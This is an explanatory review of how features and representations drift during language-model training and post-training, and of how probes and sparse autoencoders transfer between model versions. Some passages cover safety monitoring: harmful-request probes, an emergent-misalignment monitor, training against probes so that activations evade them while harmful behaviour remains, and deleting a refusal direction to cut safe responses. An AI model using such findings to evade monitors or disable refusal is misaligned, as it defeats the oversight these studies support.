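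Neuroscientists also record only a small part of the system. Suppose two groups of neurons have activities of 3 and 1, and a later area responds to the total, 4. If the activities change to 1 and 3, the total is still 4, so the later area responds the same way. An experimenter who records only the first group sees its activity fall by two thirds and cannot tell that the second group's activity rose by the same amount. In an artificial network, an experimenter could record both groups, repeat exactly the same input, and feed the old activations into the new weights to see whether they still produce the old output.

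## What happens to features and knowledge as a language model is trained further

Some developers publish checkpoints of a language model from the first step of training to the last, which lets researchers study how its features develop. Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, has 154 public checkpoints for each size, so it has become a common test case.

To follow a feature through these checkpoints, researchers first have to decide what makes it the same feature. They could identify it by the inputs that activate it or by its direction in activation space, and further training can change one without the other.

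### Matching separate dictionaries

If a researcher trains one sparse autoencoder on each of two checkpoints, the numbering of the features is arbitrary, so feature 17 in one dictionary has no connection with feature 17 in the other. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, paired features by what they respond to. They ran both checkpoints on the same 20,000 tokens and calculated, for feature u at the earlier checkpoint and feature v at the later one,

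r(u, v) = Σ (a_u(s) − ā_u)(a_v(s) − ā_v) / (‖a_u − ā_u‖ ‖a_v − ā_v‖)

where a_u(s) is the feature's activation on token s, ā_u is its average, and the sum runs over all tokens. This is an ordinary correlation. A procedure called Hungarian matching then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Suppose A correlates 0.9 with X and 0.8 with Y, while B correlates 0.85 with X and 0.1 with Y. Taking the best single match first would pair A with X and leave B with Y, for a total of 1.0. Hungarian matching pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.65. Stecher and colleagues accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted an unmatched feature at the later checkpoint as a birth and one at the earlier checkpoint as a death.

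In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, features appeared and disappeared about 40 times as often per step in the first 1,000 steps (less than 1% of training) as they did afterwards. The smaller model had 51 features that were stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start, and the larger had 49. Of these, 37 in the smaller model and 29 in the larger already existed at step 1,000, when the smaller model still predicted text badly. These features already activated on much the same inputs as at the end of training, but their directions had hardly begun to settle.

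These results are partly due to the method. A feature can be stable at four of the six checkpoints only if it exists by step 40,000. The matching also uses activations, so a feature that began to respond to different inputs would count as dead, but one that only changed direction would not.

Deleting all 51 stable features from Pythia-160M raised its prediction error by 0.90. Deleting 49 equally broad but shorter-lived features raised it by 0.57, and the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap. The difference was clearer in Pythia-410M, where deleting stable features raised the error by 0.52 and deleting shorter-lived ones raised it by 0.14. In Pythia-160M, nearly all of the increase from deleting stable features came from 19 that had no clear meaning, many of which responded to broken characters. Deleting the other 32, which responded to recognisable things such as word endings and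 connectives, made almost no difference.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A *crosscoder* avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints at once. If a_θ(x) stands for the activations of checkpoint θ on input x, the crosscoder computes

f(x) = σ(Σ E_θ a_θ(x) + b)  and  â_θ(x) = D_θ f(x) + b_θ

where the sum runs over the checkpoints and σ sets most entries to zero. All the checkpoints share the list of feature activations f(x), but each has its own decoder D_θ, which converts that list back into an estimate of the checkpoint's activations. Column i of D_θ is the direction of feature i at that checkpoint. Training reduces the reconstruction error and also penalises each feature's activation times the length of its column. If a feature doesn't help to reconstruct a checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its column there towards zero, so the length indicates how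 strongly the checkpoint represents the feature. For two checkpoints, the *relative decoder norm* is

‖D₂,ᵢ‖ / (‖D₁,ᵢ‖ + ‖D₂,ᵢ‖)

A value of 0.5 means that both checkpoints represent the feature equally strongly. Lengths of 0.9 at the first checkpoint and 0.1 at the second give a value of 0.1, which means that the feature has largely vanished by the second checkpoint.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints. Some features were present in the random starting weights and later faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. Features that depend on the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.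 Most of the features that formed during training lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints, which is close to the maximum for features that form around step 1,000, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before then.

Each feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly perpendicular to its direction afterward, so a probe fitted to an early direction would soon have detected almost nothing. The directions then rotated more slowly, and the final ones still resembled those from shortly after step 1,000.

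Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked for features that help a model choose a verb that agrees with its subject. After 1 billion tokens of training, Pythia-1B relied on detectors for word pieces such as "-ans" and single words such as "woman". Its accuracy levelled off at about 4 billion tokens, but the features it used kept changing. By 286 billion tokens, these included detectors for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, early features often served one language. Later checkpoints shared more features across languages, though Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

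Bayazit and colleagues also estimated how much each feature contributed to the right answer at each checkpoint. For a feature that responds to "man", 52% of its total effect came at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. A feature may therefore lose its influence on a task and later regain it. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit followed features with sparse autoencoders instead in *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025), and found clear thresholds in both training time and model size at which features for particular subjects appear.

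Because the checkpoints share the feature activations f(x), a crosscoder feature responds to the same inputs throughout training, and only its strength and direction can change. If a feature slowly widened from "woman" to all singular nouns, a crosscoder would have to represent this as one feature fading while another grew. Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint could track the change if the checkpoints were close enough together, but they add their own noise.

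### The output matrix also has to learn

The matrix that turns a language model's final activations into a score for each token changes during training too. A token's score is h·w, where h is the final activation vector and w is the token's row in the matrix. Between two checkpoints the score changes by

Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

The first term comes from the activations, the second from the matrix and the third from both changing together. Tests of the model's answers cannot separate them. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" the activations are (1, 2), and that the matrix row for "are" minus the row for "is" is (0.5, −0.5). Then "are" scores 0.5 lower than "is". If later training changes the difference between the rows to (0.2, 0.4), the same activations make "are" score 1 higher than "is".

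In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a crosscoder to the rows of the output matrix at 32 checkpoints, which requires the weights but no text. In three Pythia models, the matrix reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Information can be present in a model's activations for some time before its answers show it. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly from the final activations whether a subject was singular or plural, but the model still chose between verb forms at chance. In small models that the researchers trained themselves, a higher learning rate for the output matrix closed a similar gap sooner and barely affected the final error.

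### Births and deaths that come from the tool

Two sparse autoencoders can learn different features even when the network has not changed. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite an earlier finding that autoencoders trained on the same Llama-3-8B activations, but from different random starts, shared only about 30% of their features. Matching features between separately trained autoencoders can therefore make features seem to appear or disappear in the network when they have not.

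This matters for the 40-fold difference that Stecher and colleagues report, because their first two checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and some later ones are 40,000 apart. If every new dictionary added the same number of false births, the rate per step would be up to 40 times as high in the first interval as in later ones, even if the network never changed. They also report that births fall another tenfold later in training, so uneven spacing probably does not explain the whole decline.

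Some models also have *massive activations*, a few values so large that most of the variation in a layer lies along one direction. Suppose this direction is the first axis and the autoencoder has to reproduce (10, 0). It can use one feature along (1, 0) with an activation of 10. It can also use two features along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 6.25, or two along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of about 8.3. An autoencoder that limits only the number of active features can learn any of these solutions, so different runs find different ones. Deleting one feature of the first pair leaves (5, −3.75) or (5, 3.75), a large error that makes the feature look very important.

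Delisle and Tan found that the features that looked most important were often the least reproducible. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run. Across the five most affected models, 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features would have no match. The problem did not show up in the usual quality score. A dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of the variance in the activations but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. When they removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in affected models, but only 44% to 68% of features recurred across whole dictionaries.

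Stecher and colleagues trained the same type of autoencoder on Pythia-160M, one of the affected models. The features whose deletion did the most damage were also the hardest to interpret. This could be the same effect, although matching by activations may avoid some of it.

A crosscoder's results depend on which checkpoints it includes. He and colleagues found that 24% of features in their main dictionary for Pythia-1B peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% of features followed this pattern.

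### Forgetting as lost capacity or a lost readout

If a network gets worse at an old task, it may have lost the content or may only have stopped reading it correctly. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, made this distinction precise in January 2026. They give each feature i a vector φ_i, whose direction and length describe how a layer encodes it. The feature's *allocated capacity* is

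C_i = (φ_i·φ_i)² / [(φ_i·φ₁)² + (φ_i·φ₂)² + …]

The sum includes φ_i itself, so C_i is 1 if the feature is perpendicular to all the others and lower if it overlaps with any of them. With two features, further training could have these effects:

| State of the layer | φ₁ | φ₂ | C₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Overlap: φ₂ has turned towards φ₁ | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.74 |
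| Overlap and fading: φ₁ has also halved | (0.5, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.41 |
| Both have rotated together | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 |

In the last row, the first feature still has all its capacity, but a later layer that still reads it along the old direction, (1, 0), gets 0.8 of the first feature minus 0.6 of the second. Masip and colleagues call this *readout misalignment*, and a new readout along (0.8, 0.6) corrects it completely.

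Their claim that later layers can't recover lost capacity is too strong for a layer with room to spare. The vectors in the second row are the same as the overlapping keys in the two-fact memory, so the readout (1, −0.75) again avoids the interference, and doubling it works for the third row. However, longer readouts amplify noise. If a layer encodes more features than it has units, some interference is unavoidable, and if a feature's vector shrinks to zero, no readout can recover that feature.

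Their simplified model also shows when a new task damages an old feature. If that feature is the only active one and the new task uses a single readout w, the average change in one training step is

Δφ = −η (s·(w·φ) − β) w

where η is the step size, s is the feature's average squared activation on the new task, and β is the average of its activation times the target. If the new task never activates the feature, s and β are zero and the vector does not move, although a penalty on large weights would still shrink it. The danger is greatest when two tasks activate the same feature but need it to count in opposite directions.

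Masip and colleagues then trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 as five successive tasks with two classes each. Using a crosscoder, they found that the features most important for old tasks shrank in the penultimate layer but did not overlap much more than before. A new readout built from the features' current directions restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped on the others, so they concluded that the shrinking was the main cause of the lost accuracy. This is weak evidence that the network lost the content, because they did not fit the new readout to labelled images, which might have recovered more accuracy. When the network had to choose among the classes of all the tasks, the features overlapped more.

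Deliberate attempts to make a language model unlearn something often suppress the output while the hidden states keep the information, as Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*

### What post-training changes

*Post-training* turns a pretrained "base" model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) tested whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it turns that into an answer. The study covered six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The main task was to judge whether a German chat message, newspaper passage or textbook summary came from a person or an AI.

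Laubrock scored both the probes and the models' answers with *d′* ("d-prime"), a measure of sensitivity from psychology. Pair every AI text with every human text, and let A be the share of pairs in which the AI text gets the higher score for "AI". Then

d′ = √2 · z(A)

where z(A) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion A of the area below it. If A is 50%, d′ is 0. It is about 1 for 76% and 2 for 92%, and it is negative below 50%. Only the order of the scores matters. A model that always answers "human" can therefore have a high d′, provided that it leans less towards "human" for the AI texts.

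Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper passages and 3.70 for summaries. The models' own answers were mostly near chance, and some put the texts in the wrong order. Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average, which is like A falling from 50% to about 40%. The average fell in all six model families, but individual results depended on the wording of the question, and only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type got worse with all three wordings Laubrock tried.

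The probes changed much less. Laubrock fitted probes to activations at the text's own positions and transferred them between each base model and its post-trained version. On average, this lowered their scores by at most 0.15 d′ at any depth. Laubrock rescaled each version's activations separately, so the test can't detect changes in the mean or spread of individual units. It also provides little information about newspaper passages and summaries, because most probes already had the maximum score on them. Chat messages are more informative, and the largest loss on them was 0.16 d′.

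At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, probes fitted before post-training scored 0.7 to 1.9 d′ lower in the upper third of the network when applied to the post-trained model. Newly fitted probes could still detect authorship there, but in four of the six model families they were worse on at least one type of text than probes fitted and tested before post-training.

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In every base model, a probe at the last position separated true statements from false ones perfectly, which gives a d′ of 4.54, the maximum for this number of statements. Several models did not use this information in their answers until after post-training:

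| Model | d′ of answers, base model | d′ of answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The figures for the Gemma base models are less reliable because these models rarely answered "True" or "False". In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on simple statements got the negated ones backwards. Its output seems to have depended on whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". Laubrock did not test whether the models answered incorrectly on the same statements as the probe.

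### Where in the network the answers changed

*Model stitching* runs the lower layers of one checkpoint and passes their activations to the upper layers of another. Laubrock stitched base models to their versions after supervised fine-tuning. For authorship of the textbook summaries, the lower layers mattered most. Apertus had a d′ of 0.59 with 8 base layers below 24 fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.43 for the base model and −0.04 for the fine-tuned one. With 8 fine-tuned layers below 24 base ones, its d′ was −0.50. The combined models can fall outside the range of the two originals, so stitching shows which weights are enough to carry the difference, but not where the model computes it. For negated statements, the improvement depended mainly on layers 9 to 16.

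*Activation patching* replaces one checkpoint's activations at chosen positions in the prompt with those of the other checkpoint. At layer 16 of 32, patching the text positions had no effect on authorship judgments in OLMo 2 or Apertus, but patching the question and answer cue after the text transferred nearly all of the difference between the checkpoints. At lower layers, patching the text positions transferred part of the difference in Apertus but none in OLMo 2.

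In OLMo 2, fine-tuning also changed how the model represented negated statements. Inserting the fine-tuned model's layer-12 activations for the statement alone into the base model produced 82% of the improvement from fine-tuning, so the base model's upper layers could already use the new representation. The same happened when the question came after the statement, so the model did not need to know the task while reading the statement. In the other three models that Laubrock traced, this kind of exchange transferred at most 19% to 45% of the improvement, depending on the model. Post-training can therefore change more than the readout, although most of the results on authorship fit a change in the readout alone.

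Laubrock also tested whether training examples could determine which cues the answers follow. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 and Apertus contained thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but a search found none to judge whether a text came from an AI. Laubrock therefore fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles. Adding the articles raised d′ from −0.06 to 2.18 on the newspaper passages and from −0.12 to 1.39 on the summaries, but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on the chat messages.

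The signs of AI writing in news indicated the opposite in the chats, and a probe fitted to news articles in the base model also ranked the chats in the wrong order. The probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the newly trained models' answers to individual chats, compared with 0.04 when the training labels were random. The new training had apparently taught the model to use information it already represented. Fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline seen in the official version of OLMo 2, so the cause of that decline is still unknown.

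## Reading the same content from successive versions of a network

When a developer releases a new version of a model, an auditor who has a probe for harmful requests can apply it unchanged, adjust it or fit a new one. Applying it unchanged takes almost no effort, and often works better than one would expect from how much the model's internals have changed.

### What a rotation does to a fixed probe

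Suppose that the activations for harmful and harmless requests form two round clouds with the same spread, σ, and that their centres are a distance D apart. If the probe's weights have length 1 and point from one centre to the other, the average scores of the two groups differ by D, and the probe's sensitivity is d′ = D/σ. Further training then turns the line between the centres by an angle θ and changes nothing else. Only D cos θ of that line still lies along the probe's direction. The scores spread out as much as before, because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. A new probe along the turned line would have the full sensitivity, so the old one keeps a share of

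(D cos θ / σ) / (D / σ) = cos θ

This is 87% for a rotation of 30°, 50% for 60° and nothing for 90°.

The loss looks smaller when measured by *AUC*, the scale that most studies use. AUC is the A in the earlier formula d′ = √2 · z(A). It is the share of harmful–harmless pairs that the probe ranks correctly, so 0.5 is chance. An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. A rotation of 30° lowers d′ to 1.81 but AUC only to 0.90, and a rotation of 60° leaves an AUC of 0.77.

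Real clouds are not round, and their shape can matter more than the angle. Let the centres differ by (2, 0) before training and by (1.73, 1) after it, which is a rotation of 30°. The old probe reads only the first direction, where the spread is 1. How much it loses depends on the spread in the second:

| Spread in the second direction | d′ of the old probe | d′ of the best new probe | Share kept |
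|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.73 | 3.46 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 87% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.76 | 98% |

If the second direction is noisy, a new probe gains little by reading it, so the old probe loses little by ignoring it.

The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. When the two-weight network doubled its hidden activations, the old probe for "greater than 1" still ranked every input correctly and would have kept an AUC of 1, but its threshold was wrong. A monitor that flags requests needs a correct threshold as well as a good ranking.

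### Harmful requests in eight successor models

Tsatsos tested fixed probes on two successors of each of four base models. One successor was the developer's chat model. The other was a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by training the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model. The probes learned from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt that it had not learned from. The table gives the AUCs and the rotation of the line between the average safe and unsafe activations:

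| Base model | AUC on base | Reasoning model: rotation | Old probe | New probe | Chat model: rotation | Old probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 35° | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35° | 0.897 | 0.930 | 24° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31° | 0.903 | 0.923 | 17° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 31° | 0.942 | 0.958 | 17° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

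Despite rotations of 17° to 35°, the AUC of the old probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. However, the successors' activations separated the two kinds of prompt slightly better than the base models' did, so an old probe could match its earlier score and still do worse than a new one. New probes had a higher AUC than the old ones in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033.

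In the reasoning models, the old probes kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the separation that a new probe found, more than the 0.82 to 0.86 predicted from the angles alone. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions the probe ignores. This would fit the case of a noisy second direction, but the estimates for individual models are uncertain by 0.11 to 0.19. In the chat models, the old probes kept 0.88 to 0.99, sometimes more than predicted and sometimes less.

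Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". The training behind the reasoning models rotated most of them about as much as it rotated the direction for harmfulness. Models trained by reinforcement learning alone had hardly changed, so they could not provide a test.

A probe can also keep working across versions because it detects something simple that every version represents, such as alarming vocabulary. To check this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text alone. The best one, which used short sequences of characters, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, and the probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On OR-Bench, their advantage over it was only 0.03 to 0.20. At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless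 prompts that sounded harmful.

When Tsatsos applied the same probes to the reasoning models, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of these harmless but alarming prompts. The ranking of prompts transferred much better than the threshold, so an auditor who looked only at the AUC would have missed the extra false alarms.

### Reusing a dictionary of features

Training a sparse autoencoder takes much more compute than training a probe, so reusing one saves more. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training one autoencoder on Mistral-7B and another on its chat version, then swapping them. The test replaced a middle layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. On a scale where 100% means no worse and 0% means as bad as setting the whole layer to zero,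 the base autoencoder scored 98.85% on the chat model, compared with 99.01% for the chat model's own.

Setting a layer to zero is so destructive that high scores on this scale are easy to get. The two autoencoders were still close in prediction error, though. The chat model's error was 1.70 without any replacement, about 1.80 with the base autoencoder and 1.78 with its own. But these tests left out the largest activations, less than 1% of the total, which the base autoencoder reproduced badly. Training the base autoencoder on 5 million more tokens from the chat model fixed this, while training a new one took 800 million.

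Reuse failed on Gemma v1 2B, where the base autoencoder scored only about 25% on the chat model. Kissane and colleagues found that fine-tuning had changed this model's weights by an unusually large amount. But the number of changed weights does not reliably predict whether an autoencoder can be reused. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied a published autoencoder to versions of Gemma 3 1B with half the weights set to zero. The autoencoder missed 1.1% of the variance in the original model. This rose to 7.7% when the researchers removed the smallest weights, but only to 2.4% when they also considered the activations that each weight multiplies when choosing which weights to remove.

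An autoencoder may reconstruct the new activations well even though some of its features now respond to different inputs. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied autoencoders trained on the base versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 to the chat versions. Reconstruction was 7% to 8% worse than in the original setting, mostly because the text had changed to chats, not because the model had changed. But on tokens where the base and chat activations differed considerably (a cosine below 0.9), only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

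In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the base model, then did the same in the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. They combined each list into a direction approximating the one known to control refusal. Deleting the chat list's direction from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while deleting the base list's direction reduced it only to about 70%. An auditor still monitoring the base model's list would have missed most of the features that mattered in the chat model, even though the autoencoder itself had transferred well.

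This result seems to conflict with the success of Tsatsos's probes, possibly because the two studies read activations at different positions. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the request, without a chat format, while Galichin and colleagues read the position just before the answer. That explanation fits Laubrock's finding that, from the middle layers on, the activations after a text, rather than those of the text itself, carried the change that post-training made to judgments of authorship.

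### Fixed readers during training

In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) tested probes on later checkpoints than the ones they were trained on. One type of probe was a small transformer that took in activations from all layers and predicted whether the model would answer a question correctly. A probe trained at step 200,000 of OLMo 3 7B had an AUC of 0.76 at that checkpoint and 0.75 at the last one. A probe trained at step 1,400,000 did only slightly better on the last checkpoint, scoring 0.78. Another type of probe added small trained changes to the model's own weights. Its AUC fell more, from 0.67 to 0.57, perhaps because those changes suited only the weights they were trained with.

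Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between activations and correct answers is an invariant of the architecture. A simpler explanation is that the probe had partly learned which questions are hard, and hard questions stay hard throughout training. One of their own tests supports this. Adding noise to a checkpoint's weights lowered the model's average score from 49.8% to 29.2%, but the probe predicted a fall only from 51.6% to 45.6%. The probe's AUC fell only from 0.79 to 0.76, as expected if it could still distinguish hard questions from easy ones. The results also provide little evidence about linear probes, which scored only 0.58 on average even without a change of checkpoint.

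A fixed probe is harder to interpret when training changes the content it reads. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained models on synthetic documents that describe invented companies and people as real. They either trained the assistant model directly, or trained its base model and added the resulting change in weights to the assistant. Before this training, a probe for truth in Qwen3-14B distinguished statements about real and fictional entities with an AUC of 0.84. The same probe's AUC was 0.65 after direct training and 0.75 when the weight change came from the base model.

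The old probe's score may have fallen because the direction for truth moved, but the model's beliefs may also have changed. In Qwen3-14B's answers, the average probability of being real was 85 percentage points higher for real entities than for fictional ones before direct training, and only 39 points higher afterwards. Part of the drop in the probe's score could therefore come from the probe correctly reading a more confused model. However, a model's answers can change a lot while the probe's score barely falls. In Llama-3.3-70B, the difference in the answers fell from 87 to 50 points after direct training, while the old probe's AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82.

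Old directions can still be useful when nobody assumes that their meaning has stayed the same. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used them to catch *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Before fine-tuning, they found one direction for each of seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, by comparing activations under system prompts that expressed the trait with activations under prompts that contradicted it. At checkpoint k they averaged the activations over 115 neutral prompts and calculated

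Δs = (average activation at checkpoint k − average activation at the start) · d

for each trait direction d. A separate model learned from earlier fine-tuning runs how to convert the seven numbers into a rate of misaligned answers.

On 468 checkpoints from datasets not used to train it, the monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of safe ones. Using all seven numbers mattered because harmless fine-tuning also moved the activations. Two Llama runs had moved equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Nghiem and colleagues warn that a different architecture or training method may require recalibration. Their result shows that movement along the old "honesty" direction helps predict behaviour, but not that the direction still represents honesty.

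Training a model directly against a fixed probe can also make the probe uninformative. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that the activations can move to the harmless side of the probe's boundary while the harmful behaviour remains.

### Refitting, and what it leaves behind

The simplest way to follow a change is to refit the reader to each new version of the network. A refitted linear probe recovers everything that an invertible linear change has moved, but refitting it requires labelled examples for each version. Refitting an autoencoder requires no labels, but its features may no longer mean what they did before.

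In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M for five generations, each on text produced by the previous one. A control model received the same amount of training on human-written text. The original autoencoder got steadily worse at reconstructing the model's activations, relative to the control's. The model also got worse at predicting ordinary text, so this is not drift in the strict sense. Training the autoencoder further on each generation removed most of the reconstruction gap. Probes that used all of its features then worked about as well as on the control, but probes that used only the best one to five features still did worse, so the information was spread over more features than before.

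Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simpler autoencoder that has no requirement of sparsity. If its feature activations are z₁ and z₂, it reconstructs the input equally well with

z₁′ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂  and  z₂′ = −0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂

provided that the feature directions rotate to match. If z₁ alone used to indicate French text, a probe now needs both features, because z₁ = 0.8z₁′ − 0.6z₂′. A sparse autoencoder has less freedom, since mixing features usually makes more of them active. In Gemma 2 2B, refitting repaired most of the damage to probes that use few features.

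*SharedSAE* (2026) tries to keep the meanings fixed by learning one dictionary for several language models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. To add another model, the method freezes the dictionary and its descriptions and trains only a new encoder and decoder. Researchers have to check whether a description still fits in the new model, as the features for refusal show.

### Aligning two versions on shared inputs

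An old reader can sometimes work without new labels if the same inputs pass through both versions. If X holds the old activations and Y the new ones, with a row for each input, *Procrustes alignment* applies the same rotation or reflection Q that Procrustes distance uses. It comes from the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation or reflection, a set of stretches, and another rotation or reflection:

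YᵀX = USVᵀ  and  Q = UVᵀ

The old probe then reads yQ instead of the new activation y.

In the earlier example with animals, a linear layer responded to a dog with (2, 1), a wolf with (3, 0) and a cat with (1, 2). The probe score h₁ − h₂ is positive for the dog and the wolf and negative for the cat. After the rotation [ 0.8, −0.6 ; 0.6, 0.8 ], the dog's pattern is (1, 2) and its score is −1, so the old probe groups it with the cat. Matching the new patterns for the wolf and the cat, (2.4, 1.8) and (−0.4, 2.2), to their old ones, (3, 0) and (1, 2), is enough to find the rotation. This requires knowing which patterns came from the same picture, but not which animal each picture shows. Reversing the rotation returns the dog's pattern to (2, 1), and its score is 1 again.

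*Relative representations* do without Q. An observer picks a few *anchor* inputs and describes every other input by the cosines between its activations and the anchors':

r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), cos(h(x), h(a₂)), …)

A reader fitted to r(x) in one version can go straight to the next, once the anchors have passed through that version too. With the wolf and the cat as anchors, a simple reader could group the dog with whichever anchor has the higher cosine:

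| State of the layer | Dog's activations | Cosine with wolf | Cosine with cat | Grouped with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | 0.89 | 0.80 | wolf |
| After the rotation | (1, 2) | 0.89 | 0.80 | wolf |
| After doubling the second unit | (2, 2) | 0.71 | 0.86 | cat |

Rotating the activations does not change the cosines between them, but doubling one unit or adding a constant to all the activations does. A relative representation therefore works only if training preserves the angles it uses.

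An unrestricted linear map from the new activations to the old ones can undo stretches as well as rotations, and adding a constant term lets it undo shifts. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted such maps between language models of different sizes. The transferred probes performed nearly as well as probes fitted to the target model, and transferring an autoencoder from a small model reduced the compute needed to train one for a larger model by up to 50%. The disadvantage is that such a map has many more numbers to fit. For a layer of 4,096 units, it has about 16.8 million entries, and determining them takes at least 4,096 shared inputs. With fewer, the map can match the activations for those inputs perfectly and still be wrong for others.

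### Decoders that follow drifting neurons

Decoding brain recordings is harder, because nobody can give a brain exactly the same input twice. This matters for brain–computer interfaces, which turn neural activity into commands for a device. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, point out that if drift keeps accumulating, a fixed decoder's predictions will eventually be no better than chance. The brain's own circuits may face the same problem. Researchers have proposed solutions including error feedback, Hebbian learning and processes that keep each neuron's average activity steady.

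Micou and O'Leary simulated a decoder that realigns itself without labels. Each simulated neuron has a preferred stimulus direction and responds less to others, with added noise. On the first day, the decoder receives the true stimuli and learns every neuron's preferred direction. After that, it receives only the neurons' activity. Neurons with similar preferred directions tend to fire together, so the correlations between pairs of neurons show how far apart their preferred directions are.

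These correlations are not enough by themselves. If every neuron's preference turned by 40°, all the differences between neurons would be the same as before, but the decoder's answers should change by 40°. To fix the absolute directions, the decoder also uses its estimates from the previous day. It chooses the preferences that maximise

log(probability of today's correlations) + log(probability of the change since yesterday)

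The relations among the neurons show how their preferences have shifted relative to one another, and the previous estimates are used to match those relations to actual directions.

The researchers compared two kinds of drift, with speeds set so that a fixed decoder became useless after the same number of days in both. In gradual drift, every neuron's preference moved slightly each day. In sudden drift, most neurons kept their preferences and a few jumped to new ones at random. The self-adjusting decoder stayed accurate long after a fixed one had dropped to chance, and for any given population size and drift speed, it followed sudden drift more easily than gradual drift.

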